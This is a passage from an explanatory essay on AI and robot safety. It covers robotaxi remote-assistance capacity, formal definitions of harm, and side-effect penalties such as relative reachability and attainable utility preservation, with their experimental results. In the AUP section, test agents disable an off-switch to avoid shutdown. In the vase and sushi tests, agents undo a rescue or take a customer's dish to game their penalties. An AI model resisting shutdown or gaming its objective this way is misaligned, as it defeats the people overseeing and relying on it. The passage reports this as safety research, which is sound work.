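| 10 minutes | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |

Above about 39 minutes, extra questions only use up spare helpers, but below that they take cars out of service. Doubling the staff to 40, or halving the time per answer, would still leave about 400 cars stopped in the blackout. The company would need at least 73 helpers to keep up, around ten times as many as are busy on an ordinary day.

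A manager who looked only at ordinary days would think 20 helpers was generous. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, describes the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. With h helpers, and A helpers busy on average, the chance that a caller has to wait is

P = B / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(h−1)/(h−1)! + B), where B = (A^h/h!) · h/(h − A).

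For A = 6.7 and h = 20, only about 1 request in 40,000 has to wait. But the formula assumes that requests arrive independently, and in a blackout they don't, because the cars run the same software and meet the same dark traffic signals at the same time.

Goodall makes the same point on a larger scale. He estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if they all needed help at once, all the country's operators together could not serve them. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) study how to staff a remote centre when requests arrive in batches, which is closer to what happened in San Francisco.

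Stopping to request help is a reasonable default for any one of the 800 cars, which would get an answer in a minute if the others weren't also requesting help. It fails when the whole fleet does it at once, so testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem. The example also understates the problem because it assumes that stopped cars don't get in anyone's way. On a real street they block other cars, which may then request help too.

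### What Waymo changed, and the gridlock of 4 July 2026

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about regional outages. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that the cars no longer need to ask remote assistance about dark signals during a region-wide outage. Waymo also said it had given hotline staff more training and set up a way to rank urgent problems. It would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet, or when it would have more capacity.

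In the hypothetical fleet, dropping the question would lengthen the time between requests, which works better than adding a few helpers. But cars would then cross dark junctions without a person's confirmation. That is probably worthwhile if the checks rarely changed the car's decision, but Waymo's account doesn't include how often they did. The remedy also applies only to dark signals, and the next event that confuses many cars at once may involve a different question.

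On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park in the north of San Francisco, as crowds left a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion. Many people nearby had lost mobile phone service, and Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help. He also said that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. How much either problem contributed is unclear, since heavy traffic alone would have trapped many of the cars. But a crowd can both create a situation that a robotaxi struggles with and overload the phone network that connects it to a remote assistant.

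California already had a law on how robotaxi companies deal with first responders before the March hearing. The law, AB 1777, lets emergency services tell robotaxis to stay away from an area. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who had called the hearing, contrasted the law's 30-second requirement with the wait of about 50 minutes on Waymo's hotline. A faster hotline would help a fire crew reach the company, but it wouldn't shorten the cars' own wait for assistance.

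In the days after the blackout, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of "safety, accountability and responsiveness", according to the Cyprus Mail. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wanted the federal government to go further and require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also argued that a company should need additional permits once its fleet exceeds a certain size, to show that it can handle a large-scale failure. Koopman gave the example of an earthquake, which could knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut off the phone network all at once.

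## Defining harm so that a machine can compute it

When no person answers in time, a robot has to compare its options itself, so its program needs a measure of harm. Most attempts to write one start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, under which a robot's act harms someone if that person would have been better off had the robot acted otherwise.

A program can apply this definition with a single subtraction, given a number for how well off the person is, called a utility, and another for how well off they would have been. The second number is hard to get because nobody ever observes it. The definition also gives odd results in some cases where both numbers are obvious.

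### Cases where the simple definition fails

One problem is pre-emption, in which a second cause would have produced the same outcome if the first had not. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, repeat an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. By the simple definition, the heart attack did him no harm.

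The same problem can arise with machines. In another example, a military drone misidentifies a refugee camp as a rebel camp and bombs it. The rebels were about to attack the refugees and would have killed them all. Most people would still say that the drone harmed the refugees.

The simple definition also does not distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this definition Batman has harmed him.

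Omissions are difficult because some seem to be harms and others don't. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a doctor who neglects to give a patient the standard treatment, and a bystander who doesn't treat the patient either. If the patient dies and treatment would have saved him, the subtraction gives the same result for both. Yet the doctor seems to have harmed the patient, while the bystander only failed to help.

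Bradley concluded from such problems that philosophers should replace the concept of harm with better-behaved ones. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble". Robot designers could follow his advice by scoring only how well off people end up, without asking what would have happened otherwise. An example with two medical treatments shows why they might hesitate to do so.

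### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, so a program that scores only outcomes cannot choose between them. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would favour Treatment 1, because Treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it.

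They measure this difference with a formula, which in simplified notation is

harm(a) = Σₑ P(e) · max{0, U(ā, e) − U(a, e)}.

Here e is everything about a case that the agent's choice does not affect, such as a patient's allergies, and P(e) is the probability of e. U(a, e) is the person's utility if the agent takes action a. The default action used for comparison is ā, which in this example is no treatment.

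The formula compares the two outcomes case by case and keeps only the losses. A gain for one patient therefore can't cancel a loss for another. The gains add up separately to the expected benefit, and benefit minus harm equals the total change in expected utility. For 100 patients, the figures are:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80 | 80 |
| Patients who recover only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
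| Patients who die but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

The harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. The second figure is based on the assumption that the 20% of patients allergic to Treatment 2 are as likely as anyone else to recover untreated, so half of them would have lived.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues have it maximise U − λ · harm, where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. The agent is indifferent between the treatments if λ is 0 and chooses Treatment 1 for any positive λ.

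They also applied the formula to published trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, lowering the dose could remove 90% of the expected harm and give up only 2% of the improvement.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

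The reward scheme of Arora and colleagues gives fixed scores for success, error and fallback, so it depends only on what the agent did and what happened. Richens and colleagues call such objectives factual. They prove that an agent maximising any factual objective will, under some change in conditions, choose needlessly harmful actions, even if engineers retrain it after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have done less harm with at least as much expected utility.

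The proof relies on the fact that outcome statistics don't show which individuals do well under which action. Suppose that half of patients would recover without treatment, and half would recover if given drug A. If the same patients recover with or without the drug, it harms nobody. If the drug instead saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived, its harm is 0.5. In both scenarios, a trial that gives each patient either the drug or nothing would show 50% recovery in each group.

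A second drug, B, also has a 50% recovery rate, but its effect on a patient is unrelated to whether that patient would recover untreated. Its harm is 0.25. An agent choosing between the drugs should pick A in the first situation and B in the second. A factual objective gives each drug the same score in both situations, so it leads to the wrong choice in at least one of them.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

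- Somebody has specified the default action.
- No hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome.
- The person's utility depends on the outcome to some extent. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would fall outside the theorem.
- The agent makes a single decision, although the researchers sketch an extension to sequences of decisions.

The theorem shows that a bad change in conditions exists, but not that such changes are common. For an agent that maximises the user's expected utility, it applies only when a less harmful action has exactly the same expected utility as the chosen one, because the agent would already have chosen any action with higher utility. In practice, the worry is near-ties, where an agent accepts a lot of harm for a tiny gain, as with aripiprazole.

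Penalising risk isn't a reliable substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, Alice has $80 in the stock market and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes that trade, however strong the penalty, because the trade doesn't reduce the market's fluctuations. If the penalty is strong enough, it cancels her investment. An assistant that penalises harm strongly enough makes the trade, because it doesn't count losses that the market would have caused anyway.

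### Causes, contrasts and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues start from the same kind of causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. A program can change one variable and recalculate the rest. The simple test of causation compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Beckers and colleagues replace it with a more flexible test that also lets a program hold some facts at their actual values while it changes the action.

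This solves the Batman case. The cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If the program removes the heart attack but holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

Their definition is contrastive, meaning that it asks whether one action rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. An action harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

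- the person's utility is below a default utility, d;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something worse.

The default utility is meant to separate harm from failing to benefit. Robin has no claim to Batman's golf clubs, so his default is to have none, and Batman does not harm him by keeping them. If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddie and got new clubs every season, the default could include the clubs. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. A waiter who gets no tip falls below the default in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

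In one application of the definition, a self-driving car finds a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. The car would hit the vehicle in 8 seconds, but its maker assumes a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence without alerting the driver, Bob, and injures him. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him more severely. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle.

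By the simple definition, the car did Bob no harm, since he would otherwise have ended up with 0. The contrastive definition gives a different result:

1. Bob's utility is 0.5, which is below the default of 1.
2. The program changes the action so that the car does not steer, but holds fixed the fact that it never hit the stationary vehicle. Bob's utility is then 1.
3. Steering therefore caused a utility of 0.5 rather than 1, and harmed Bob.
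4. If the program holds nothing fixed, the car hits the vehicle and Bob gets 0. The harm is therefore not strict.

Step 2 describes an impossible drive, in which the car neither steers nor hits what is in front of it, to isolate the fence's effect on Bob. The maker can then admit that the car harmed him but argue that the harm was justified because the alternative was worse.

Bob replies that the car had a third option, which was to alert him. He says he would then have swerved around the vehicle and escaped unhurt. Adding this option to the model makes the harm strict. The definition shows that the dispute is about which options to include and whether Bob is right about his own driving, but it doesn't settle who is right.

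### Putting a number on harm

A robot choosing between two bad options needs to know how much harm each would do. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, set the amount at

max{0, min(d, u′) − u},

where u is the person's actual utility and u′ is the utility in the contrasting outcome. If several contrasts qualify, the largest result counts. The minimum keeps the formula from demanding more than the default or more than was possible. Suppose a waiter expects $20 but the diner has only $5 in cash. A tip of $5 then does no harm, and a tip of $1 does $4 worth.

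For Bob's car, the formula scores both options as equally harmful. Steering into the fence scores min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5, and doing nothing and hitting the vehicle scores min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5. If the fence injury were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, steering would score 0.6 and doing nothing 0.4, so a car that minimised this score would choose the more severe crash. Counting only strict harm avoids the problem, because steering then scores 0. Beckers and colleagues mention this version but leave it aside because they think the extra condition rarely matters. It does matter in emergencies where a car has to choose the lesser injury.

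The default utility can also make a machine too cautious. In another example, a medicine keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would either cure the patient completely (utility 1) or, with probability p, kill them (utility 0). If the patient has got used to the medicine, Beckers and colleagues consider 0.5 a reasonable default. The medicine then does no harm, and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. They think this captures the idea that one shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. But an agent that only minimised harm would refuse the surgery even if it succeeded 999 times in 1,000, like the agents in SafeMaze that always went to the safe square. Weighing benefits against harms, as the formula with λ does, would avoid this, and Beckers and colleagues define benefit separately for such cases.

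They also question whether a machine should multiply harm by its true probability. Suppose a driverless car has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a fatal crash on a trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A fast, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slow one 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000. The expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the car should drive slowly. Yet most people drive at the limit and would prefer a car that does too.

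Beckers and colleagues reproduce this preference by replacing each probability with a weight, and setting the weight of a 1 in 2,000,000 risk to zero. This describes how people behave when they have learned from experience to ignore a danger. It seems dangerous as a rule for robots, because the events that nobody planned for are often ones that people have learned to ignore. People can also give a danger too much weight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths rose.

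### Where the two accounts disagree

The two teams get different numbers for the same pair of treatments:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0 | 0.10 |
| Beckers and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment, and take being cured as the default. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients to die. Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and they count all of these deaths as harm because the treatment killed the patients before the disease could. Without this allowance for pre-emption, the harm from Treatment 2 would also be 16%, since a fifth of the patients it kills would have died under any option.

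Their main objection to using no treatment as the default is that a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. A program that only minimised harm would choose this over Treatment 2, even though 30 more patients in every 100 would die. The objection is weaker against an agent that maximises U − λ · harm, because U includes the patients whom treatment saves. In this example, the agent would choose Treatment 2 over no treatment unless λ were above 3.

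Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harm against no treatment or a placebo, not against the best possible drug for each patient. They also argue that a decision can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. In one example, an officer sees one of his soldiers drowning and doesn't try to rescue him, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. The contrastive definition holds fixed the fact that this other sniper didn't fire, so it counts the officer's decision as a harm, although the soldier would have died either way.

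Richens and colleagues handle cases like these by choosing which chains of causes to include. In one story, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing $2. In another, a marksman shoots Bob dead to save him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal structure, but people tend to think that the thief harmed Bob and the marksman did not. Richens and colleagues conclude that people are asking about the direct effect in the first story and the total effect in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result. The criticism is fair, though a modeller can tailor the result in much the same way by choosing the default utility.

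The definitions also differ in how much computation they need. The contrastive definition requires a program to search through the alternative actions and the sets of facts it might hold fixed, and 20 such facts form over a million sets. Beckers and colleagues expect real models of harm to be small enough for this search. Richens and colleagues doubt it, and point out that even their drug model has a continuous range of doses. A robot's speed and steering angle are continuous too. The contrastive definition therefore seems better suited to working out afterwards what harmed whom, while the definition with a default action seems better suited to a robot that has to decide within a second.

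### The doorway compared with a world without the robot

In the doorway example, staying puts Person X at risk and reversing puts Person Y at risk. Suppose that neither would be hurt if the robot weren't there. Multiplying each injury's probability by its severity gives the expected harm compared with that world:

| Action | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.10 × 10 | 1.0 |
| Reverse | 0.02 × 20 | 0.4 |

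By this measure, the robot should reverse. It would remain the better choice until Y's risk reached 5%, where 0.05 × 20 = 1.0.

Both accounts give these numbers. The first uses the robot's absence as the default. The robot can't choose to be absent, but Richens and colleagues allow any policy or event as the comparison. The second sets the default utility to that of being unhurt, and the robot's other action would have left the injured person unhurt. The accounts agree here because the scene involves no pre-emption.

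A program that followed Bradley's advice and scored only injuries would get the same numbers, because every injury counts as a harm when nobody would otherwise be hurt. A definition of harm changes the answer only if people might be hurt anyway, or if designers choose a different baseline, such as the robot staying where it is. The comparison also assumes that a unit of severity matters equally whoever suffers it.

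### What the robot can calculate without a causal model

In an unanticipated situation, the robot probably has no reliable causal model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the full model is unrealistic in complex settings. They suggest that neural networks could learn approximate models, and that a simulator can replay exactly the same case with a different action. However, a simulator contains only what its developers thought to include.

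If the robot knows how often each action turns out badly, it can still calculate lower and upper limits on the harm. Let r₀ be the chance of a good outcome under the default and r the chance under the action. The probability that the action turns a good outcome into a bad one is at least max{0, r₀ − r} and at most min{r₀, 1 − r}. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues recommend using the upper limit in place of the true harm, as a cautious estimate.

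Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use limits of this kind to study what an observer can infer about the harm an AI system believes it is causing. They assume that the system has learned the true effects of its actions in a familiar setting. Their printed formula appears to contain a mistake, because it puts the harm from both treatments between 0.3 and 0.5, when the correct values are 0 and 0.1. The limits above follow from their definition and give a range of 0 to 0.2. This range is also the same for both treatments, so an observer can't use it to tell which is safer.

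These limits can be more useful in the doorway case. If nobody would be hurt without the robot, r₀ is 1 and both limits equal 1 − r, the risk of injury. Suppose instead that the fire would have given X a 4% risk of the same injury without the robot. The chance that staying causes harm is then between 6% and 10%, so the expected harm is between 0.6 and 1.0. Reversing still scores 0.4 if it returns X to the original 4% risk. That is below the range for staying, so the robot could rank its options without knowing which of X's possible injuries it would be responsible for.

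This works only if the robot knows the risks, and a new situation may change them. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments work in its usual patients. It then encounters patients in whom another drug keeps blood pressure fixed at a high level. Two causal models fit all the earlier data equally well. One predicts that the first treatment will succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%, while the other predicts 80% and 40%. The better treatment therefore depends on which model is right, and no amount of data from the usual patients could show that.

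They prove that if an AI system learns only that something has changed, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't allow an observer to rule out any decision. Someone who had watched the hospital robot make a thousand ordinary deliveries could not use them to rule out either staying or reversing. If the observer knows that the change holds a known condition constant, and that condition was common in the earlier data, they can sometimes show that one option is worse than another. This is a reason for engineers to vary conditions during testing.

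Without any probabilities, the robot could compare worst cases, one of the decision rules that Beckers and colleagues say can be applied to harm. The worst result of staying is an injury of severity 10 and the worst result of reversing is one of severity 20, so the robot would stay, whereas expected harm favoured reversing. The worst-case rule still requires a causal model that includes Y. If the model has no variable for a person behind the robot, both rules assign reversing a harm of 0, whether Y's actual risk is 2% or 90%.

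## Choosing what harm is measured against

Whether the hospital robot should reverse out of the doorway depends on the baseline, which is the course of events its designers compare each action with. If the baseline is a world with no robot in it, the robot should reverse out. The designers could instead choose the robot staying where it is as the baseline.

If the baseline is staying put, staying does no harm, because the formula of Richens and colleagues then compares an outcome with itself. Reversing still puts Person Y at risk, so its expected harm remains 0.4. Reversing also takes Person X out of danger, but that is a benefit, and the formula counts only losses as harm.

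| Baseline | Harm from staying | Harm from reversing | Less harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no robot | 1.0 | 0.4 | Reverse |
| The robot stays put | 0 | 0.4 | Stay |
| The robot reverses | 1.0 | 0 | Reverse |

If the baseline is one of the robot's own options, that option's harm score is zero, so an agent that only minimised harm would never have a reason to choose another. Raising X's risk from 10% to 90% would not change the second row.

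The baseline matters less if the robot also counts benefits. Suppose it maximises U − λ · harm, as Richens and colleagues propose. Staying has an expected utility of −1.0 and reversing −0.4. If the baseline is staying put, reversing scores −0.4 − 0.4λ and staying scores −1.0, so the robot reverses when λ is below 1.5. If the baseline is the robot's absence, it reverses for any λ.

Even "no robot" can mean two things, depending on when the comparison starts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates beneficial from detrimental performance at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available. If that is the morning, when the cart is still in its storeroom, the doorway stays clear without the agent. But if the agent is an emergency program that takes over when the alarm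 sounds, the cart would still be standing in the doorway without it, so the baseline is the second row of the table.

### Conditions a robot must not disturb

Some researchers have tried to avoid defining harm by limiting a robot's side effects, meaning changes to the world that its task did not call for. In an early attempt, Weld and Etzioni gave a planning program a list of conditions to leave alone (*The First Law of Robotics*, 1994). One of their examples is a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, which its order did not forbid.

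Let W₀ be the state of the world when someone gives the command, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each action in the plan. A plan satisfies "don't disturb C" if

C true in W₀ implies C true in every one of W₁, …, Wₙ.

A weaker condition, "restore C", requires C to be true again only in Wₙ, when the robot has finished. Weld and Etzioni rank "don't disturb" conditions above the person's order and "restore" conditions below it. A robot should refuse to destroy something valuable, but it shouldn't refuse a job because it can't put everything back afterwards.

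The planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. In one example, a software agent has to free up disk space without deleting files that aren't backed up on tape. It considers deleting a paper but finds no backup. It can then copy the paper to tape first, look for something else to delete, or refuse the order.

The baseline here is the state of the world when the command is given. The agent must not add violations, but it doesn't have to repair old ones. If a file that should be private is already readable, the agent can leave it readable. In the doorway example, the result again depends on when the robot got its order. If it got the order in the storeroom, blocking the door makes the condition "the doorway is clear" false, which is a new violation. If it got a new order while standing in the doorway, the condition was already false, so the robot can stay there without adding a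 violation.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete information and is the only cause of change, neither of which is true in a hospital. They also considered having the agent stop people from harming themselves, but saw several problems, including that it might tidy up while somebody was still working or neglect useful work to keep checking for dangers. Their method still needs a person to write the list of conditions, and nobody can complete that list for an unanticipated situation.

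### Relative reachability

Later methods replace the list with a general measure of change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent the following total reward at each step:

r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Deviations are penalised rather than banned because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty, whereas the small gain from taking a short cut through a vase would not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

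One simple choice for d is whether the robot can get back to the baseline state. But then the robot receives the full penalty for breaking one vase and no more for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states the robot has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max{0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)}.

N is the number of possible states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to state x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can reach x at all and 0 if it cannot. In the discounted version, R is smaller the more steps the robot needs to reach x.

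A small example is a corridor of four squares, with a robot on square 1 and a crate on square 2. The robot can push the crate to the right but can't pull it back or get past it. This allows six arrangements: one with the crate on square 2, two with it on square 3 and three with it on square 4.

- With the crate on square 2, the robot can still reach all six.
- With the crate on square 3, it can reach five.
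- With the crate on square 4, it can reach three.

The penalty relative to the original position is 1/6 after one push and 3/6 after two. The simpler measure would give 1 in both cases, because the crate can't go back to square 2 in either.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the two measures on a slightly larger grid, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again, and a longer route leaves it movable. They scaled the results so that 1 meant the best behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour. Agents with the simpler measure scored 0, the same as agents with no penalty. Those with relative reachability scored close to 1.

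Computing relative reachability exactly is impractical outside small grids because a program has to consider every pair of states, and a million states form a trillion ordered pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Designers give it a set of extra reward functions, called auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does its best to collect that reward. The penalty compares each action with ∅, doing nothing:

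penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its task. This method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP.

Suppose the robot in the corridor is deciding whether to push the crate for the first time. One auxiliary reward gives a point for every step that begins with the crate on square 2, and another does the same for square 4. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

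| Auxiliary reward | Value after pushing | Value after doing nothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate on square 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Crate on square 4 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0.81 |

The penalty is 9.81, and dividing it by 10 + 7.29 = 17.29 gives 0.57. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues normally used, the push reduces the robot's task reward by 0.38 points.

The penalty for a second push would be only 0.07, because neither auxiliary reward depends on keeping the crate on square 3. AUP therefore protects a feature of the world only if some auxiliary reward depends on it. Turner and colleagues found that this was less of a problem than they expected. Actions that destroy one option often destroy many others, and in their box test, five random rewards were enough for the agent to avoid the corner.

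The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage a robot from avoiding shutdown. If the robot predicts that someone is about to switch it off, hiding would leave it able to achieve more than doing nothing would, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. In a test with an off-switch, the versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the full version of AUP left it alone. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also keep an agent from making desirable changes.

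### Three baselines and how each fails

Both measures need a baseline, and researchers have mainly compared three.

The starting state is the simplest baseline. It works when only the robot changes the world, but otherwise it also penalises the robot for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a customer, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so agents that used the starting state with relative reachability or AUP took the dish off the belt before it reached the customer.

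Comparing the world with what it would have been if the robot had never acted solves this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it also gives the robot a reason to undo its own good results. In another grid, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the discounted version of relative reachability counts the intact vase as a deviation, because states with a broken vase are now further away. This penalty recurs at every step, so after collecting its reward for rescuing the vase, the agent put it back on the belt to break.

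The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would happen if the robot did nothing from the current step on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot is penalised for putting it back.

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's sushi | Rescues the vase |
| Never having acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then lets it break |
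| Doing nothing from this step on | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase |

These results are for discounted relative reachability. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than none.

Stepwise inaction needs one correction because it misses delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The program therefore has to simulate several steps of doing nothing after the action, and compare the outcome with that of doing nothing for the same number of steps without the action.

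A more serious problem arises when doing nothing is dangerous. If a car on a winding road does nothing, it drives off the road. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, measured against that outcome, the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because a crash would have spilled it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes the opposite mistake, in which an agent treats taking its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive option.

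Which mistake is more likely depends on the measure. AUP counts changes in both directions, so it penalises steering because steering preserves abilities that a crash would destroy. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it doesn't penalise steering, but it also doesn't penalise other damage that the crash would have caused.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task. The hospital robot has the same problem. With stepwise inaction as the baseline, staying in the doorway always has a penalty of zero, however far ahead the program simulates, because it is comparing staying with staying.

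### The SafeLife experiments

These early tests used grids with a few dozen states, while SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, has billions. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. An agent earns points for creating patterns in some places or removing them from others. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are easy to destroy. The game measures side effects by comparing the final board with boards that would have developed if the agent had never acted.

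Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels that changed only when the agent acted, the penalty reduced side effects at some cost in points. In pattern removal, for example, a penalty weight of 1.0 cut side effects from 27% to 19% of the possible maximum and the score from 76% to 70%. On levels where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, the results were much worse:

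| Penalty weight | Task score | Side effects on green patterns | Side effects on yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 10% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

All figures are shares of the maximum for each level. Random variation alone produces a yellow score of about 10%. With a weight of 0.5, the agent destroyed nearly all the yellow patterns to return the board to its starting state, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale. With a weight of 1.5, it did almost nothing.

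Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They let an agent explore at random and trained a small network to compress what it saw into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. On levels with randomly appearing cells, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on those levels.

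The results were more mixed on the static levels. The AUP agent caused 28% of the unpenalised agent's side effects on the easier creation task, 63% on a creation task with more green cells, and about 75% on pattern removal. On the last two tasks, the agent with the starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent but earned less reward. Turner and colleagues could not explain why one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

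SafeLife cannot reveal the problem of the car on the bend because its safety score uses inaction as the baseline. An agent that stands still gets a perfect score, while one that saves a green pattern from dying out would count as having caused a side effect.

### What newer work has added

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts AUP as one of several objectives in a strict ranking, with the task at the bottom, so no amount of task reward can outweigh an avoidable impact. Weld and Etzioni ranked "don't disturb" above orders for the same reason. But a strict ranking makes the choice of baseline more important, because success at the task can't compensate for departing from the baseline.

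*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP and a related method protect the agent's own options, and applies its own safety check to harm to the people in the agent's care. The objection partly holds in the doorway case, since the robot could make nearly all its future deliveries even if X got hurt. But it is not decisive, because in one of the 2019 tests AUP agents learned to walk around a person. Bumping into the person removed the person from the grid, which changed what the agent could achieve. AUP would still not penalise an injury that affected none of the auxiliary rewards.

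The idea has also spread to software agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites work on side effects and reversibility as a precedent for training AI models that operate software tools. It compares ways of training such models on examples of actions to avoid. None of the resulting models learned to fall back on asking for clarification in tasks where the intended contact was ambiguous.

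### Keeping people's options open

Salge's proposal that robots should protect people's empowerment is a rival to these penalties, because it measures what people can do instead of what the robot can do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use a quantity from information theory for this, the channel capacity between a person's actions and what happens next:

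E = max I(A; S′),

where A is the person's action, S′ is the resulting state and I is the information that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. If chance plays no part, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about.

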